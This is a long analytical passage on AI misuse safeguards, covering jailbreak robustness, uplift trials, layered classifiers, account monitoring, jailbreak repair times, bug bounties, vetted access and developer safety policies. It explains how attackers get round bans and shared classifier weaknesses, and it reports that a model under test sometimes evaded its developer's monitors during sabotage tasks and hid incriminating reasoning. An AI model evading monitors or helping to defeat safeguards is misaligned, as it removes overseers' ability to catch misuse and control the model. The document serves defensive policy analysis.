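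Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. For a novice who could never succeed alone, the time saved is infinite, so comparing it with the time spent on evasion is no longer useful. Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent, although a jailbreak that one attacker shares helps all the others at once.

The safety case also assumes that the assistant can cause large-scale harm only by helping novices. This assumption matters more now than it did in 2025. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors have more than $30,000 and may be better at breaking safeguards than the red-teamers the developer timed. A safety case limited to novices leaves out what may be the most serious part of the risk from such a model.

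Finally, the safeguards have to stay on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's own risk report, that the company's biological classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are a small group compared with the public, so the added risk may have been slight. But red-teaming the classifiers for longer would not have revealed the gap, because they were not running on those conversations.

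### What a laboratory trial found about novices

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of uplift, which researchers have rarely measured in people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift should be a core safety metric, and that developers rely too much on benchmarks and red-teaming instead of trials with people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their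 safety classifiers turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

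This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but poor evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds for the core tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had a year.

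Small gains could in theory multiply over a long project. If AI made each of ten steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 29 times as likely to succeed. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.3. But this estimate covers only three tasks, and participants did not have to join them into one continuous project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

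The trial's result is hard to convert into a required rise in robustness, because what matters is how much AI adds to the success rate people achieve without it. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely adds 40% of that rate. A later model that makes success three times as likely adds 200%, so its uplift is five times as large, although the success rate has only about doubled between the two models. The trial's interval is also consistent with no effect, so the true uplift of the mid-2025 models could be close to zero, and even a modest later effect would then be many times larger.

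Newer models are more capable, and people are getting better at using them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to look at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were much too high, which is a reason to be careful with expert judgements used where a safety case lacks evidence.

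### What Anthropic concluded about Mythos 5

A year after that trial began, Anthropic's experts tested a much stronger model, focusing on trained scientists. In one exercise, Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with someone skilled at using AI and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

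Going from 72.5 days to two is a speed-up of about 36 times, or one and a half orders of magnitude. But no team worked without AI, so the comparison rests on the graders' guess, and there were only six teams. The teams also only wrote plans. If an attacker needed 73 days of planning and 200 days of laboratory work, cutting the planning to two days would shorten the whole project by only about a quarter.

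The model also had clear weaknesses. Five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found it too optimistic, prone to overcomplicated designs and poor at recovering from its own errors. Anthropic could not test whether any of the biological designs would work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) stresses that a new biological sequence is far from being a dangerous organism, which would need several further properties to cause large-scale harm.

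Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

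Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its models safe enough to sell, so its admission that they significantly help well-resourced attackers carries some weight. Its evidence is consistent with the laboratory trial's. A novice may be unable to spot wrong advice or carry out correct advice, while an expert can do both, and Anthropic's testers found that the model gave more help to users who already knew more. Uplift therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a developer that plans only for novices could underestimate it.

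Anthropic also thinks that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights, which making jailbreaks harder doesn't prevent. If 1% of attackers get through with a jailbreak and another 0.2% by other means, making successful jailbreaks ten times rarer reduces the total from 1.2% to 0.3%, a factor of four. As the safeguards become more robust, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from routes they don't cover.

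### What documented cyber misuse adds

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate the parts of an attack, rather than in technical skill. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which the company published in September 2026, describes further cases from seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. According to WDBO, Anthropic said that elaborate cyber attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that even individuals can pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

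If that is right, both the number of capable attackers and their chance of success have risen, but the cases do not show by how much. The ban figures include only the people Anthropic caught, and a rise in bans could mean more attackers or better detection. There is also no comparison group of similar attackers who used other tools, so nobody can tell how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

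Cyber crime is common enough for investigators to collect better data on it. They could record which attacks relied on a jailbroken model and how much damage those attacks did, then estimate the product of *N*, *b*, *s* and *D* directly instead of guessing each term. They can't estimate the risk of engineered pandemics this way, because a single case would already be a catastrophe.

### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

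Comparing a model with the previous one doesn't show how much risk is acceptable, so some researchers have looked at industries that set absolute limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues collected several of these limits.

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public, per plant and year | Unacceptable above one in 10,000, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
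| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people, per year | Unacceptable at one in 10,000, acceptable at one in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people, per year | Unacceptable at one in a billion, acceptable at one in 100 billion |

British and Swiss regulators differ by a factor of 100,000 on how often an accident may kill 1,000 people. Applied to AI, that difference would affect the required robustness more than almost any plausible gain in capability. In the first example, the new model's 200 attackers would carry out ten attacks a year if all of them got past the safeguards. If each attack killed 1,000 people, the safeguards could let through at most one attacker in ten million under the British "acceptable" limit, and one in a trillion under the Swiss limit.

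Holding risk constant, by contrast, allowed a failure rate of one in a hundred. Even a rate of one in 100,000, which OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke called insufficient, would only just reach the level that Britain treats as unacceptable for dangerous transport. The number of attackers here is hypothetical, and a smaller number would relax every figure. Still, holding AI misuse to the standards of these industries would require raising robustness by far more than a factor of ten, to a level that testing could not confirm.

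Such comparisons are difficult because risk limits use different units. Aviation limits are per flight-hour and nuclear limits are per plant, but it isn't obvious what unit an AI limit should use. If five companies each keep their risk below one in a million, the total can reach five in a million. US regulators of rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three kinds of accident, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This raised the total permitted risk only from 90 to 100 in a million, although comparing the old and new limits directly would suggest it had more than tripled.

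### Should AI have such limits?

Koessler and colleagues think that limits on risk are better in principle than the limits on capability that AI companies use, because harm is what people care about. Expressing risk limits in one unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare biological and cyber risks and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And regulators could let companies find the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit.

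The main argument against a strict limit on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, which is easy when the inputs are so uncertain. In Clymer and colleagues' method, a developer could halve its estimated risk just by assuming half as many misuse attempts. Setting the limit also requires a value judgment about how many expected deaths a new medicine or a scientific advance is worth.

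As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they would inform decisions but not settle them. This seems sensible for now, but risk estimates, which could be used to determine how robust safeguards must be, remain the least developed part of the system.

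Later work has not filled the gap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats that limits for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are hard to set without reliable estimates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes safety cases that show that misuse risk is "tolerably low", either because the model lacks the capability or because safeguards contain it. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should translate such terms into numbers, but they give no value for their own limit, *T*.

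When a risk rating has no numbers, readers can't tell how much the risk has changed. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk could have doubled or grown a hundredfold. If a company rated misuse risk this way, outsiders couldn't work out how much stronger its safeguards had to become.

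Relative figures can mislead too. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and they want limits on the absolute increase in risk a system causes. By that standard, a tenfold rise in a tiny risk may need no response, while a 10% rise in a large one may need a strong one. Requiring every more capable model to be ten times more robust would be wrong in both cases.

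Many industries set two limits on risk instead of one. They forbid any activity whose risk is above the higher limit. Between the two, a company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call the rule vague and say that it can stifle innovation, but AI developers could apply it even while estimates of *N* and *s* remain poor, because they know the cost of a safeguard much better than the number of attackers. Under this rule, a developer would struggle to justify leaving out a classifier that adds about 1% to computing costs, like the one that Anthropic's researchers described in January 2026. Redirecting almost every biology question to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would need a much stronger justification.

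## Can monitoring, vetted access and quick repair stand in for robustness?

A jailbreak does harm only if someone can use it for long enough to prepare an attack. Developers can therefore reduce misuse without making jailbreaks harder to find. They can look for attackers and close their accounts, repair a weakness soon after someone finds it, and give the most dangerous capabilities only to vetted customers. Anthropic needs such measures because it expects people to keep finding jailbreaks of its models. It aims to work with its partners to find the major ones first and fix them before anyone uses them for harm.

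Monitoring, vetted access and quick repair can replace a good deal of robustness when an attack takes months of help from the model, but very little when the attacker needs only one answer.

### When layers fail together

If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through. If instead 2% of attacks defeat all three layers together, and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest, about 2.1% get through (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), which is 21 times as many.

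Once layers share a weakness, improving them separately achieves almost nothing, as the table shows.

| Change to the system | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Each layer misses only 1% of the other attacks | 2.0% |
| A fourth layer with the same weakness | 2.0% |
| A fourth layer that catches 90% of all attacks, including the 2% | 0.2% |

The last row is the best argument for monitoring and vetting. Checking who the customer is, or what an account has done over a month, may catch an attack that gets past every system that reads only a single request.

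Layers built from similar models are especially likely to share weaknesses. A developer may base its classifiers on the same kind of language model they protect, and use another such model to write the training examples. If one of these models fails to recognize a disguised request as harmful, the others may fail for the same reason. If the examples omit a type of attack, several layers may be trained without it.

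Measurements suggest that combining layers of defense helps, but that the layers are not fully independent. Anthropic's probe and larger classifier caught more attacks together than either did alone, but each of the 13 high-risk jailbreaks of Anthropic's older design got past both an input and an output classifier.

To calculate how many attacks get through, a developer needs to know how often each layer misses the attacks that get past the others. Suppose a model fails to refuse 8.5% of attacks and its classifier misses 10% of all attacks. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.85% of attacks get through. But if the classifier misses 60% of the attacks that the model fails to refuse, 5.1% get through, six times as many. Published figures often cover only one layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, and warns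 that they measure only one layer. Anthropic says that Fable 5's combined defences make it very difficult to misuse, but gives no rate at which attacks defeat all of them.

### Catching attackers over time

Monitoring works best against people who need a lot of help. If each harmful exchange has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, independently of the others, an attacker who needs one exchange has a 95% chance of finishing on one account, while an attacker who needs 50 has only a 7.7% chance. But if a disguise works so consistently that the chance of a ban falls to 0.1% per exchange, 95% of attackers would complete all 50.

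A ban also delays an attacker only until he gets another account. Suppose he needs 200 answers, loses his account after every 20, and takes two days to replace it. He needs nine replacements, which add 18 days. If he can buy stolen logins in minutes, the bans barely slow him down. As early as 2025, Anthropic paid outside firms to search forums and black markets for leaked credentials as well as jailbreaks.

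OpenAI treats suspicious accounts more strictly before it bans them. For accounts it considers higher-risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and OpenAI monitors more of the user's activity. This makes repeated jailbreak attempts less useful, provided the attacker can't start again with a clean account.

A model can sometimes evade the monitors that watch it. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, mainly to stop it from taking unauthorised actions of its own. According to the system card, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. An attacker who has jailbroken a model could presumably give it the same instruction, so a monitor that relies on written reasoning may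 fail along with the model's refusals.

### Why developers want to keep the data

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that attackers can spread sophisticated misuse over many sessions and accounts. A monitor that checks each exchange separately and immediately discards it cannot link the parts of such an attack. It may also miss a thief who uses a company's login, because only a comparison with earlier activity would show that the account's activity has become unusual.

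For this reason, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days when it launched Fable 5. The rule also covered business customers who could previously have their data discarded immediately. Anthropic says that it did not introduce the rule to train on enterprise data, and that it never trains on such data without explicit permission.

Keeping data for thirty days is still too short to cover some attackers' projects. If an attacker spreads questions evenly over six months, the retained data cover about a sixth of them at any time. The developer keeps older exchanges only if it has already opened an investigation or the law requires it.

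Many companies, especially in regulated industries, could not easily accept the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped it less than three months after introducing it. In August, OpenAI had announced a rival system, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen logins and attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic seeing the data.

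This gives more protection than discarding everything, but it makes the response depend on the customer. A bank with a large security team may act on a warning within minutes, while a smaller company may leave it until after the weekend. The attacker could also be an insider who knows the people reviewing the warnings. If someone spreads an attack across several companies' accounts, separate storage could make the connection harder to see unless Anthropic can combine the warnings.

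The new system was not yet fully in place in November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default but temporarily offers eligible customers zero retention for their own internal business applications. Classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic loses much of its ability to search past requests for attacks carried out slowly through these accounts. The added risk is probably small because established companies are unlikely to plan attacks, though the requests of someone using an employee's stolen login would also go unretained.

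### How long a jailbreak stays open

Suppose that after each repair, attackers need an average of 30 days to find another universal jailbreak, and the developer closes it three days later. The system is then open for three days out of every 33, or about 9% of the time. If *F* is the average time to find a jailbreak and *R* the average time to close it, the share of time the system is open is

*R* / (*F* + *R*).

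Quick repair can stand in for robustness in this formula. Closing jailbreaks in 7.2 hours instead of three days reduces the share of time that a jailbreak is open from 9% to about 1%. Making jailbreaks ten times harder to find, with repair still taking three days, has the same effect.

The repair time must include the time before the developer learns of the jailbreak. If an attacker uses one quietly for 27 days and the developer then fixes it in three, *R* is 30 days and the system is vulnerable half the time. Cutting the fix to an hour would reduce this only to about 47%, because most of the delay comes before detection.

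The risk from a three-day opening depends on how long an attacker needs access to cause a particular harm. Suppose he needs 20 days, and repair times vary exponentially around the three-day average. Only about one opening in 800 lasts that long, so with about 11 openings a year, the chance that at least one does is around 1.4%. But 72% of openings last at least a day, so an attacker who needs one day of access will probably get it from the first jailbreak he hears about. If he needs only a single answer, an hour may be enough, and a later repair can't take the answer back.

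Biological weapons are often treated as a case where quick repair helps, because laboratory work raises new questions over weeks or months. But an attacker who knows his questions in advance could ask them all in an afternoon and save the answers. Fixing the jailbreak afterwards would then deny him help only with problems he had not foreseen. Repair therefore protects best when the attacker has to return to the model after trying something in the real world.

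Cyber attacks are harder to classify. Whether an attack counts as long help depends on how long it takes compared with *R*, not on the number of exchanges, because an attack can take hundreds of exchanges and an AI agent may get through them in hours. A working exploit for widely used software is closer to a single answer, since an attacker who has it can keep using it after the developer closes the jailbreak, until the software's maintainers fix the flaw.

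After Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the few remaining answers might not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and an attacker would try variations. The 18-day period between the suspension and the end of the export controls is not a measure of normal repair time, because it included the government's review as well as engineering.

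How quickly developers can generally repair jailbreaks is disputed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports Google's view that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both views could be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets the company raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a basic ability of the model and would take a long time to fix.

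Repairs also have to last. OpenAI retests jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still cover them. This prevents an old weakness from returning unnoticed, but it is little help in predicting how soon someone will find a new one.

### Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working, since the developer may hear about it from the finder before any attacker uses it. It also gives the finder a reason not to sell the jailbreak. But bounties help only if skilled people take part and the developer acts on their reports.

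Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Researchers had to be accepted into the program, sign a nondisclosure agreement and let the company grade their reports using criteria they could not see. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed.

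Some secrecy is sensible because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. But permanent secrecy can leave other systems exposed. If the same jailbreak works on three companies' models and a confidentiality agreement lets the finder tell only one, that company can fix its model in three days while the other two stay vulnerable indefinitely. The agreement may also prevent governments from learning about the weakness, and some skilled researchers refuse to sign one.

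The companies grade the reports themselves, and they have a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is because a serious one is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered, since a record of a known danger might help someone sue them later.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, so it lacks one of the main attractions of a bounty.

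Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. *R* has no upper limit for a developer that ignores such a report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers could publish after a limited period. Software security has worked this way since 1988, when a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute began passing reports to vendors. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly proposes that the US government collect reports of jailbreak incidents centrally and assess their severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which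 tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing. Still, a company is unlikely to fix a jailbreak that nobody can report to it.

### Giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users

Vetting customers reduces the number of possible attackers, not each attacker's chance of beating the safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

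Vetting cannot replace Fable 5's safeguards, because the public model has the same underlying capabilities as the one vetted partners use. An attacker who found a universal cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would get much of what Anthropic reserves for those partners without being vetted. Vetting could replace the safeguards only if the public model lacked the dangerous capabilities.

Vetting makes strict public safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate work. Security teams and biologists whom a classifier would block can apply for the less restricted model, so the developer has less reason to weaken protection for everyone. Anthropic said in July that it expected to keep blocking high-risk cyber work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors".

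Vetted access can fail through mistaken approvals, malicious employees and stolen logins. If a developer gave an unblocked model to 1,000 organisations with 20 users each, and one user in 10,000 would misuse it, two of the 20,000 users would be dangerous. If thieves also stole a login from 1% of the organisations each year, they would add ten attackers a year. In this example, checking how well applicants protect their accounts matters more than checking their intentions. In 2025, Anthropic examined both an organisation's legitimacy and its information security before exempting its users from some classifiers.

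Access has widened since June. By September, Anthropic had separate verification programmes for cyber security and the life sciences, but still limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. Approved biologists would get safeguards suited to professional research, but the other restrictions would still apply to them. This limits the damage from a stolen account, since a biologist's login would not unlock the cyber capabilities.

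Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) invites organisations to apply through expanded versions of both programmes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers outside the cyber programme can now also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs. Restricting the model to one task is a reasonable alternative to vetting each user, if the user can't redirect it to other work.

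Anthropic has made its public model, Fable, less restrictive than it was in June while also offering vetted access. In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported before the launch that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully it chose them.

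OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes plans to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders with safeguards adapted to authorised security work. OpenAI's earlier terms for vetted cyber access to GPT-5.5 barred approved organisations from passing the access on to their customers or building it into products for outsiders. Without such a rule, one approval could give thousands of unvetted people access.

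### How to tell whether these measures work

A developer could test its monitoring by hiring people to pose as ordinary customers and misuse the model, without telling the monitoring team. The developer would learn how many testers the team caught, how quickly, and how much help the model had given them by then. Suppose the team catches 40 of 50 testers and bans 200 real attackers in the same period. If real attackers are about as easy to catch as the testers, there were roughly 250 of them and 50 escaped. If real attackers hide better than the testers, the number who escaped would be higher.

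The developer could also measure whether monitoring shares a weakness with the other layers. It would collect jailbreaks that have already beaten the classifiers and refusal training, use them in realistic projects, and count how many the monitors miss. If the monitors catch all of 30 unrelated jailbreaks, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of such attacks. To show a miss rate below 1%, the monitors would have to catch all of about 300, and a developer with strong safeguards may not have that many jailbreaks to test.

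The useful measures of repair are the time from a jailbreak's first use to its detection, the time from detection to repair, and the share of the jailbreak's variations that still work after the repair. Averages would hide the most important cases, because one jailbreak that keeps working for three months can matter more than 20 that are fixed in a day. To test vetted access, a developer could submit applications from fake organisations and record how many it approves. It could also report how often real approved accounts are stolen or misused.

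The companies' main public statements describe their readiness but don't give times for detecting or repairing jailbreaks. Anthropic promised to have a team watch its key reporting channels around the clock, and to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. That promise doesn't cover the time before confirmation or the time a full repair would take. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also describes a round-the-clock response programme but gives no detection or repair times.

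Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that their independent body publish, for each model, how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. With those figures, outsiders could estimate how long a system stays vulnerable instead of relying on hypothetical numbers like 30 days and three. They would still have to estimate how long attackers use a jailbreak before anyone reports it.

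## What do developers' policies and governments' rules require now?

The leading developers decide for themselves whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for release, under policies they write and can change. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these policies, so their wording matters more than it did. Most of the policies require a convincing argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but few state how hard a model must be to jailbreak.

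### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. It has four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks a developer should then make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions on the model or quick detection of misuse, and a strong case that attackers cannot reliably keep using jailbreaks to get around these measures. Anthropic expects to meet this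 standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

Anthropic's own commitment at this threshold is more concrete. It promises vetted access, red-teaming, bug bounties, intelligence on attackers, and classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could check the classifier promise by attacking the old and new versions with equal effort, but the policy does not specify how to measure robustness or how much effort to use. The baseline may also be low, since red-teamers have fully jailbroken a later version of that design.

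The second threshold concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry here, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic thus agrees that some gains in capability call for more robustness, though it does not say how much more.

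Anthropic's own commitment does not rise in the same way. It promises only to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. This difference has not yet been decisive, because Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 could replace those specialists, but it would become important with the first model that can.

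A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the safeguards required for that level. Anthropic has since given up its general commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argues that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to predict when Anthropic would hold a model back. The clearest remaining case is when Anthropic is about to build a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

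At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the evidence is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval only when the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

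Anthropic publishes the main evidence in Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months instead of with each new model. A significantly more capable model gets its own analysis between reports. The reports must describe the safeguards and how well they work, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also has to report when its practice has departed from an earlier description. A risk report made public the gap in its biological classifiers for contractors' conversations, so such disclosures can reveal failures that red-teaming would miss.

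Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk. In April, the company expanded that role slightly by letting the Trust request a review at other times (Anthropic, 2026). A separate annual review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards were adequate.

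None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyber attacks, so the policy has no dedicated standard for the kind of safeguard that Amazon's researchers bypassed in June, though the company protects against cyber misuse under other rules.

Anthropic has had trouble with a numerical margin before. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in tests of dangerous capabilities. A year later, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The buffer concerned capabilities, but a required robustness margin could fail for the same reason if the company could not measure it reliably.

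### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and "Critical" when it creates a new route.

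OpenAI promises not to release a model at either level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For each way a user could cause severe harm, OpenAI can support the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient with one or more of the claims in the table.

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Red-teamers' success for a given amount of resources; results of jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
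| Usage monitoring | OpenAI catches attackers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | How accurately monitors detect misuse; time to patch a new jailbreak; red-teamers' success in opening new accounts |
| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm | Gradual release to more users, with monitoring for abuse |

A model can therefore pass even if it is easy to jailbreak, provided OpenAI makes a good enough case for its monitoring or its choice of users. This flexibility makes sense for a specialist product such as GPT-6 Cyber, which strict refusals would make useless to its customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released it in November 2026 only to a small group of vetted customers, who are supposed to use it to find and exploit security flaws.

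In its framework, OpenAI says that it chooses a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold the safeguard must meet. But it does not publish the thresholds there or explain how they should change as models improve. So when AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, nobody outside OpenAI could have used the framework to tell whether that was a pass or a failure.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, but the lists of possible evidence are still useful because outsiders can see from them which results to ask for.

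OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. OpenAI brings in outsiders to attack its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and good testers are available, so its framework does not require an independent test before every release.

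OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition could be very easy to meet if the other developer's safeguards were as weak as Grok 4.5's. Most of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's judgment about the overall risk, which is hard for outsiders to check.

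### The first release at the Critical level

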